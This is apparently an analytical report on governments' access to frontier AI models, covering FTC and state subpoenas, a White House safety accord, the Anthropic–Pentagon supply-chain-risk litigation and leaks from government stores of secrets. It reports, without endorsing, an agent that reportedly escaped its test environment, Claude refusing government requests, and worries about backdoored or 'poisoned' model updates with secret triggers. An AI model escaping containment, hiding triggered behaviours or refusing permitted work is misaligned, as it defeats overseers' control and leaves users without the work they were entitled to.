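The FTC wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also lists marketing materials, which suggests the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency reportedly also plans to question senior executives and send demands to other organisations. Neither CBS nor Engadget reported a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic, or any demand for code or weights. The documents are still sensitive because they may show how an agent escaped its test environment.

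The FTC had already compelled answers from some of the same companies. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies to report on chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they tested the chatbots' effects on children and what they did with personal information from the conversations. The orders were for a study of the industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

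California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). State law lets the attorney general demand papers and testimony before deciding whether to sue. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in mid-October, alleging breaches of consumer protection law. A lawsuit is another way to get access, because each side can ask the other for evidence before trial. In software cases, that evidence can include source code, and the judge can limit who sees it and where.

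A congressional inquiry usually starts with a letter or an invitation, which a company can decline unless the committee issues a subpoena. In late 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about an attack in which hackers linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model. The head of the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities appeared in December. The committee wanted an explanation of the attack and did not ask for the model.

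### European demands

The AI Act does not require the European Commission to announce its binding requests for documents or model access, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has made them.

The best-known European demands relied on other laws and involved xAI and X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. In July 2025 X announced that French prosecutors had asked for its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses which posts users see, and for real-time data on all posts. X refused, calling the investigation politically motivated and claiming a legal right not to comply. Investigators searched its Paris offices in February 2026. By then they were also looking into content produced by xAI's chatbot, Grok, so the search was not simply a response to the refusal. Still, it shows that a company with offices in a country may not be able to control what investigators take.

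The European Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, and later that month it opened a formal investigation. The order barred X from deleting material that officials might demand later, but did not itself give them access to any documents. X restricted Grok's image tool.

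### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies agreed to introduce internal controls to monitor what their models can do, set up teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to supervise the teams.

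None of these commitments gives the government access to a model. The auditors will need some access, but the list does not specify whether they may examine code and weights or only read the companies' own reports. The companies also hire the auditors, who may be reluctant to offend a client.

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who will recommend how the government should oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that on 15 October it adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group, and its other leaders include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and Michael. At its first official meeting the group agreed to commission a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules.

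The group's clearest proposal is an incident-reporting system, which Michael is to build. Companies would use it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said in October that the group was considering making such reports mandatory. He gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, and said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems. A permanent duty to report would need a legal basis. The administration could ask Congress for one, or try section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect safety reports.

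Clayton wants companies to be "candid", but Ferguson's FTC is investigating two of them and could use a frank report to the group as evidence unless the rules prevent it. American aviation has dealt with a similar conflict by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect confidential reports of safety problems. The administration has not announced a comparable arrangement for AI.

No detailed proposal from the group for independent verification appears to be public, which leaves the auditors under the accord as the nearest equivalent. On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates for parts of the accord. CNA (2026) gives them from a White House statement:

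| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

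CNA mentions no penalty for missing a deadline and no requirement that companies publish the audits or show them to officials. By the December deadlines, companies only have to appoint people and announce a process, so they could meet them before an auditor has examined any model.

### Has any government demanded a codebase or weights?

The absence of a public case is only limited evidence that no government has made such a demand. Several of the legal powers that governments could use come with secrecy rules, and much of the US testing programme is confidential or classified, so a government could have made one without the public learning of it.

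CAISI's testing may be the closest known case of government access to weights. NIST states that developers "provide CAISI with models" and that testing can take place in classified environments. Providing models could mean only giving CAISI an account on the developer's servers. Classified testing may go further, because secret networks are normally separate from the internet and someone may have to install a copy of the weights inside. If an agency controls that copy, the government has custody of the weights, even though the developer agreed, whereas if the developer's cleared staff or a cloud company controls it, the government can only use the model. NIST's announcement does not specify who would control such a copy.

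By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others to use their models in classified systems, the Washington Examiner reported. These agreements are sales, and a contract may let the military run a model without letting it copy or examine the weights.

None of these cases is good evidence that a government has demanded a frontier developer's entire codebase. France's demand to X comes closest to a compulsory request for code. Prosecutors wanted an important piece of the company's software, but it ranked social media posts and was not part of a frontier model. A formal request from the Commission for an AI developer's source code would be much closer to a demand for a frontier developer's codebase.

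### How the companies responded

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Five companies accepted CAISI testing, and six signed the White House accord |
| Negotiation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly commented on the draft framework; Meta, under pressure to accept testing, said that it expected to sign an agreement |
| Limited disclosure | OpenAI announced that it had submitted Astra to a confidential review |
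| Refusal | X rejected the French request for its algorithm and data |
| Litigation | xAI challenged a California disclosure law; Anthropic challenged a Pentagon designation |

The FTC and California inquiries are hard to place in this table, because companies usually negotiate the scope of such demands in private and may hand over some documents while objecting to others.

Anthropic has tried to change the rules. In a letter of 15 October to California's governor, it argued that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a "serious risk". CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company opposed a requirement to build "kill switches" for entire models, preferring to disable a single agent or cut off one customer. Members of the US House had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July that would let officials order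 such shutdowns.

The company also circulated a draft federal bill, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only to prevent an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators from a Commerce Department register could examine developers, and would have to tell the department about an imminent threat within 72 hours.

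Anthropic's bill would give outside evaluators a firmer role than the accord does, because they would have to tell the government about the worst dangers. It would also protect Anthropic from a repeat of June, when the Commerce Department restricted its models without first going to a judge. The News International notes that the thresholds are high and that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, a step Democrats have resisted.

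In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That decision followed a dispute about how the military could use Claude and did not involve a demand for code or weights.

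## Is a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms a security risk?

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows the department to exclude the product from them. The department issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, winning one case in August and losing the other in September. The dispute arose because the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic would not agree to two uses.

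### What the Pentagon asked for

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin decided the first case on largely undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national-security customers. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

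The terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, which meant Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

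Anthropic gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The department replied that the law already set the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. They therefore disagreed about who should decide whether to allow a use that is legal but unwise.

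Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research, traded draft clauses by email from 4 December to 4 March. The government later filed the emails in court. Lin's detailed account of the emails mentions no request for Anthropic's codebase, weights or customer data.

Officials' use of the word "access" may explain some of the public confusion. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that the military needed "full access" to the models, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. In context, both men were asking for permission to use Claude for more tasks. The department already ran Claude on systems that Anthropic could not enter, and Anthropic could not see the prompts after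 it supplied the model to the department or its main contractor. Lin did not have to decide whether the department could also copy or examine the weights.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

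Michael wrote the risk assessment afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

### The government's case and Anthropic's replies

Michael made his case in a four-page assessment and, after Anthropic sued, in additional declarations. He first argued that Claude might refuse a lawful order because Anthropic had trained it to. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models, for example against helping to make biological weapons. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, found in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". PJ Media's *Claude’s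 Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary, reports that the refused requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic replied that the CDC had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that the company had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also said that, apart from the argument over terms, government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Anthropic said the two prohibitions existed only in the contract and that it had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems.

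These replies address past refusals better than future ones. A company that can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents can presumably train its next model to refuse to select targets, and a buyer could worry about that even if Anthropic had no plan to do it.

The second argument was Michael's warning that Anthropic could introduce "hidden biases or backdoors" into those later versions, or that Claude could "drift" as the company fed it new data. Anthropic answered that a deployed model is static. The company cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement. The department and its cloud providers test each new model on realistic tasks before approving it, and the department decides when to install it.

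The government still argued, more narrowly, that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. If Anthropic openly trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, testing would probably reveal it, because the department could try the tasks it cared about. A behaviour set off by a secret trigger could pass the same tests, so the technical worry is reasonable. But the government gave Lin no evidence that its tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so replacing Claude with a competitor's product would not remove the worry.

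The third argument was that Anthropic might withhold its service during a military operation. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off. Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" in classified deployments. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business, declared that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model.

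The government then dropped the claim. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates, and the government later said in a filing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) confirms that the government also abandoned the claim in the D.C. Circuit. The claim had been the most alarming part of the case, and Anthropic could have corrected it in a short technical briefing if the department had asked.

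Michael had two pieces of evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. First, by his account, the company's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, though a commander might see the call as an unacceptable delay. Second, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal or that Claude could do the job. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

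The fourth argument was about staff. Michael pointed out in his 17 March declaration that Anthropic employs many foreign nationals, including people from China, where an intelligence law can oblige citizens to help the state. Anthropic replied that employees with US security clearances had built its models for classified use. Other American developers also employ foreign nationals, so the argument holds only if there is reason to think Anthropic manages the risk worse than they do. The department had investigated the company for 18 months before clearing it for secret work. Lin did not discuss the foreign workforce, and the D.C. Circuit did not mention it in the summary of reasons at the start of its opinion.

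The government told Lin that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. She found that this was the only remaining reason that applied to Anthropic and not to other AI suppliers.

### Two laws with different wording

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words, and each court gave weight to the words that differ.

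| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, as Lin read it | No, as the D.C. Circuit majority read it |
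| Decision | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Under both laws, the Secretary must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### Why Judge Lin set the first designation aside

Lin interpreted "adversary" in light of the verbs that follow it. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems, and the department's instructions from 2012 referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". She concluded that the law covers covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its position openly and repeatedly, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary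 by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms, even if the customer stops trusting it.

She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that the law requires. He declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress contained any discussion of alternatives. Under the department's rules, the undersecretary for intelligence is supposed to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. The department could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude. Government lawyers replied that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not raised that problem in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary rules already restrict some subcontractors.

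The rest of the ruling depended on the government's motive. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids officials from punishing a company for what it says about public matters. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them even without that speech.

Lin found direct evidence in the documents. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was using the negotiations for "public relations". In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Officials had also acted as if they did not believe their own warning. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael had continued to negotiate after calling the company an unacceptable threat. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on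 Mythos, a newer model with strong hacking abilities.

The government argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. Lin answered that the prohibitions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a supply-chain risk. Her point is weaker than she suggested, because the department adopted its "any lawful use" policy only near the end of those two years. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence against the government's argument. A disagreement over a military contract does not easily explain a ban covering agencies with no national security role, or an order telling contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the order to contractors.

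Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She did not require the department to buy or use Claude.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It concluded that a financial risk to one company was outweighed by the harm of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

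Section 4713 does not mention an adversary, so the majority did not have to decide whether Anthropic was one. The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to suppliers with bad motives. The majority disagreed because people can manipulate a thing without meaning harm. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority counted arranging, operating or controlling a product as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's reasons.

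The text gives the majority some support, because the list also includes "extract data", which a supplier could do for commercial reasons without meaning the government harm. But every software company arranges and controls its product, so the majority's definition of "manipulate" covers ordinary design work. The law also requires that the supplier's action threaten to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's function, but the same broad definition could apply to "manipulate" there. The main remaining limit is that the Secretary must find the exclusion necessary, and courts usually defer to him on that judgment.

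On the facts, the majority relied on the trained restrictions, the earlier refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's central inference that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Lin had described the same prohibitions as purely contractual, but she was considering whether Anthropic could enforce them on a deployed model, which it could not. Katsas was considering what the company could put into a model before delivery, so both findings can be true. The difficult step in Katsas's reasoning is inferring that Anthropic might train Claude to enforce the two prohibitions from the fact that it could.

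The two courts differ more sharply over the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, but Lin found retaliation. This may be partly because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit examined an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, while Lin reviewed a designation along with Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's order to contractors. But the same officials issued both designations in the same week, and Lin found that the designation she reviewed was retaliatory, as were the wider orders.

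The courts also disagreed about procedure. Section 4713 normally requires notice before a designation but allows a delay if national security urgently requires it. Hegseth claimed urgency but gave the department 180 days to remove Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's objection that the department wanted to keep using a product it was forbidding contractors to use. A gradual withdrawal may be sensible when soldiers depend on a system, but it makes the department's claim that it could not wait a few days for a reply harder to believe. The majority held that prompt notice afterwards and a fair chance to contest the decision were enough.

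Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's best reply is that the Secretary must still find that the risk is real and that no milder remedy would address it. But these requirements would do little to protect a contractor if a court accepts a refused contract term as evidence of the risk and accepts that cancelling the contract would not be enough.

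### What has happened since

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against "hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor. It warned that American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept in light of the dissent, because the meaning of "manipulate" would matter to any supplier that builds limits into its software.

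In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment removed the first designation and blocked the wider ban. The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department.

### Assurance to the buyer and protection from attackers

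A buyer wants to know that a product will do what the buyer orders. The product also needs protection from people who would steal it, tamper with it or disable it. These are different kinds of security, and a product can have the second without the first, as when a vault won't open with its owner's combination but is still very hard to rob.

The Pentagon's strongest arguments were about assurance. If Claude helps run a missile-defence system and refuses to identify an incoming missile as a target, the result is equally bad whatever Anthropic's motives. A supplier that rules out two uses gives the military less assurance than one that rules out none, if the second supplier's model works as well. Anthropic reduced the problem by being open about its prohibitions, which let the department plan around them.

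Changing the contract would have given the department only part of the assurance it wanted. Another developer could accept "all lawful uses" and still deliver a model that sometimes refuses, because refusals come from training and may be hard to predict. The government also told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was its fear, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting the department's terms.

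Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that Claude might not be reliable enough for them. If Claude cannot choose targets reliably, removing the prohibition would let commanders order it to do so but would not make it more reliable. The department would learn more about Claude's reliability by testing it on the intended tasks than from the contract. If the results were poor, or the terms unacceptable, the department could buy from another supplier. Lin made this point in March when she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

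The case contains much less evidence about protection from attackers. Lin's order describes no outsider stealing Claude's weights or tampering with them. Apart from the argument about foreign staff, the government presented Anthropic itself as the danger. The company had its security clearance, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest federal cloud-security approvals for unclassified work. The department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for "malicious or unintended" intrusions, and the government did not claim that the audit had found wrongdoing. These facts are modest evidence in Anthropic's favour, but the clearance and cloud approvals do not show whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights from the company's own servers.

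Anthropic's refusal did not directly protect the weights either. The two prohibitions limited what the department could do with Claude but did not change where the model was stored. The exclusion could make the weights slightly more secure if it leads the department or a contractor to delete a copy. But the department would then need another developer's model, and might hold a copy of that one instead.

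Tampering involves both kinds of security. If Anthropic failed to keep out a spy, and the spy planted a hidden behaviour in Claude Gov, the department would have a model it could not rely on. The department would need to check any model that replaced Claude for such tampering too.

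## How can government access weaken security?

When a government examines or keeps a developer's code, models or data, people can reach that material from places the developer does not control, so it may leak even if every official behaves well. This problem differs from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was about what the military could do with Claude. The added risk depends largely on the kind of access.

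| Added risk | Query access | Inspection | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy to steal | Only recorded outputs | Only notes or files that inspectors take away | Yes |
| More people with access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One store of several companies' secrets | Test results and logins | Reports and notes | Yes, possibly whole models |
| Use beyond the request | Yes, while the account is open | Whatever inspectors remember or record | Yes, out of the developer's sight |
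| A permanent channel that intruders can use | If the account stays open between tests | If the inspectors' connection stays in place | If the developer sends updates automatically |

### Another copy to steal

The best-known case of a government losing dangerous software involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost all experts believe came from the agency. The first batch included ways to break into firewalls, one of which used a flaw that Cisco had not known about and had to fix. On 14 April 2017 the group released tools for attacking Windows, including EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a computer across a network without its user clicking on anything.

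Four weeks later, on 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Ransomware encrypts files so that attackers can demand money to release them. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June 2017 a more destructive program called NotPetya used the same tool. Both governments attributed it to the Russian military.

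Investigators have never said publicly who took the tools or how. The NSA has not confirmed that it made them, though Microsoft's president said it did two days after WannaCry appeared. The agency apparently developed the tools itself rather than demanding them from a company, so the case is evidence about how well it guards its own secrets.

Like EternalBlue, model weights work as well in a stolen copy as in the original. Weights are much larger, so a thief would need more time and would be easier to notice. But the loss would be harder to repair, because no update from the developer can disable a model that a thief runs on his own computers. Microsoft, by contrast, had issued a fix for the Windows flaw a month before EternalBlue leaked, and WannaCry spread among machines whose owners had not installed it.

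### More people with access

Every form of government access adds people who could leak material or have their passwords stolen. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took secret material home for about twenty years before the FBI arrested him in August 2016. Prosecutors said investigators had seized some 50 terabytes of digital data, though not all of it was necessarily secret. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping defence information, but prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of it to anyone.

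A frontier model's weights would probably have fitted on Martin's drives. RAND's highest security level requires protection equal to that given to top-secret material, and his case suggests that an insider can defeat such protection.

Government reviewers increase the risk of a leak by a larger proportion when few people already know the secret. Suppose each person with access independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year. If 500 employees have access, the yearly risk is about 4.9 per cent, and 30 reviewers raise it to about 5.2 per cent. If only ten employees know a training method, the same 30 reviewers quadruple the risk, from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. A developer that divides its know-how among small groups therefore has more to lose from a review of its entire codebase than one that lets most of its engineers read everything.

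### One store of several companies' secrets

When an agency collects secrets from many organisations, a thief can gain more from a single break-in. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, announced in June 2015 that intruders had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees. In July it disclosed a second theft, of background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The records covered debts, drug use, mental health treatment and contacts abroad. The intruders also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

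In a 2016 report, investigators for the House Oversight Committee reconstructed the break-in at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM had discovered one intruder in March 2014, watched him for two months and removed him. By then another intruder had entered with a login belonging to a contractor that did background checks, and he copied the background-check files that summer. OPM's inspector general had warned for years about weak security. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but China blamed criminals.

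The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has lost companies' secrets to hackers. In 2016 hackers broke into its EDGAR filing system and copied earnings announcements before publication. The SEC said in 2019 that traders had traded ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. Better security at the companies would not have prevented this, because the hackers took the regulator's copies.

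A break-in at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) involved records closer to those an AI regulator would want. In January 2024 an intruder entered a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the files, but warned the plants that this was possible.

CAISI has testing agreements with five frontier developers. If it stores their test results together, a thief could learn from one break-in which safeguards fail on which models. Storing the results separately, with different keys and staff, would reduce the risk but be somewhat less convenient. CAISI has not published how it stores this material.

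### Use beyond the request

A government may use material in ways the developer did not agree to. This can weaken security as well as breach trust, because each new use usually exposes the material to more people and computers. An agency may also learn of a flaw and prefer to exploit it rather than report it. The NSA reportedly used its EternalBlue exploit for more than five years and told Microsoft about the underlying flaw only after learning that the exploit had been stolen, which left Windows users exposed in the meantime. An agency that found a way past a developer's defences while inspecting its code would face the same temptation.

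The clearest evidence that written limits can fail comes from customer data. A surveillance-court opinion published in 2023 described about 278,000 improper FBI searches of data collected under Section 702, including searches for people arrested at protests in 2020. The FBI said it had since tightened its rules. The people who ran these searches had legitimate access to the data, so encryption against outsiders would not have stopped them.

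The recipient can also change after a developer agrees to share. CAISI is a civilian body that had shared findings with outside researchers. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, and that the National Cyber Director and his allies wanted more say over testing. If a developer trusts CAISI with a model, a security agency might later decide what happens to the results.

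An agency could also use an account with the safeguards off to plan its own hacking operations. The developer may notice this in its logs, but only if it runs the model on its own servers.

### A permanent channel: Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American phone companies to build systems that can isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to investigators with a court order. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had entered phone companies' networks. The FBI and CISA confirmed the following month that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.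 A foreign intelligence service could use such information to work out which of its agents the FBI was watching.

In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official described how the hackers reached the wiretap systems. These systems were one of several targets, and the hackers did not necessarily get in through them. At two companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA wiretap system. Security agencies saw them target features of Cisco equipment, and many of the systems they entered kept inadequate logs. By December 2024, they had entered around 80 providers in the US and abroad and accessed the communications of about 150 people they had targeted.

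By the FBI's account, the hackers were inside those two companies before they reached the wiretap systems. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of the privacy group EPIC (2025), which attributes the hack's success to the wiretap systems. The systems gave the hackers something valuable to find, but a phone company with better general security might have kept them away from both its ordinary records and its wiretaps.

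The campaign was larger than it first seemed. By August 2025 investigators had traced it to at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries, according to the Daily Herald. The FBI had told at least 600 organisations that the group was interested in their systems, Defense One (2025) reported.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government had also heard about four years earlier that weak security in the phone networks had created a "perilous" situation. After the hack, the Federal Communications Commission interpreted the wiretap law as requiring companies to secure their networks, but it withdrew that rule in late 2025 in favour of voluntary commitments. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) describes Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint that AT&T and Verizon had refused to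 show her outside reviews of their security. The companies must still maintain the wiretap systems, but the public has little way to tell how well they protect them.

An older case is better evidence that intruders can exploit an access system itself. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access interface in a Vodafone telephone switch. Vodafone Greece had not bought the software to manage legal wiretaps, but the switch already contained the functions that copied calls, and the intruders turned them on.

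### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

The Greek case is part of the evidence in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a well-known paper about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. By 2015 many messaging services and phones used keys that only the customer held. American and British leaders wanted companies to be able to unlock the data when a court or minister approved. The paper argued that companies could not do this without creating serious risks for everyone else. Its fifteen authors included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of modern cryptography.

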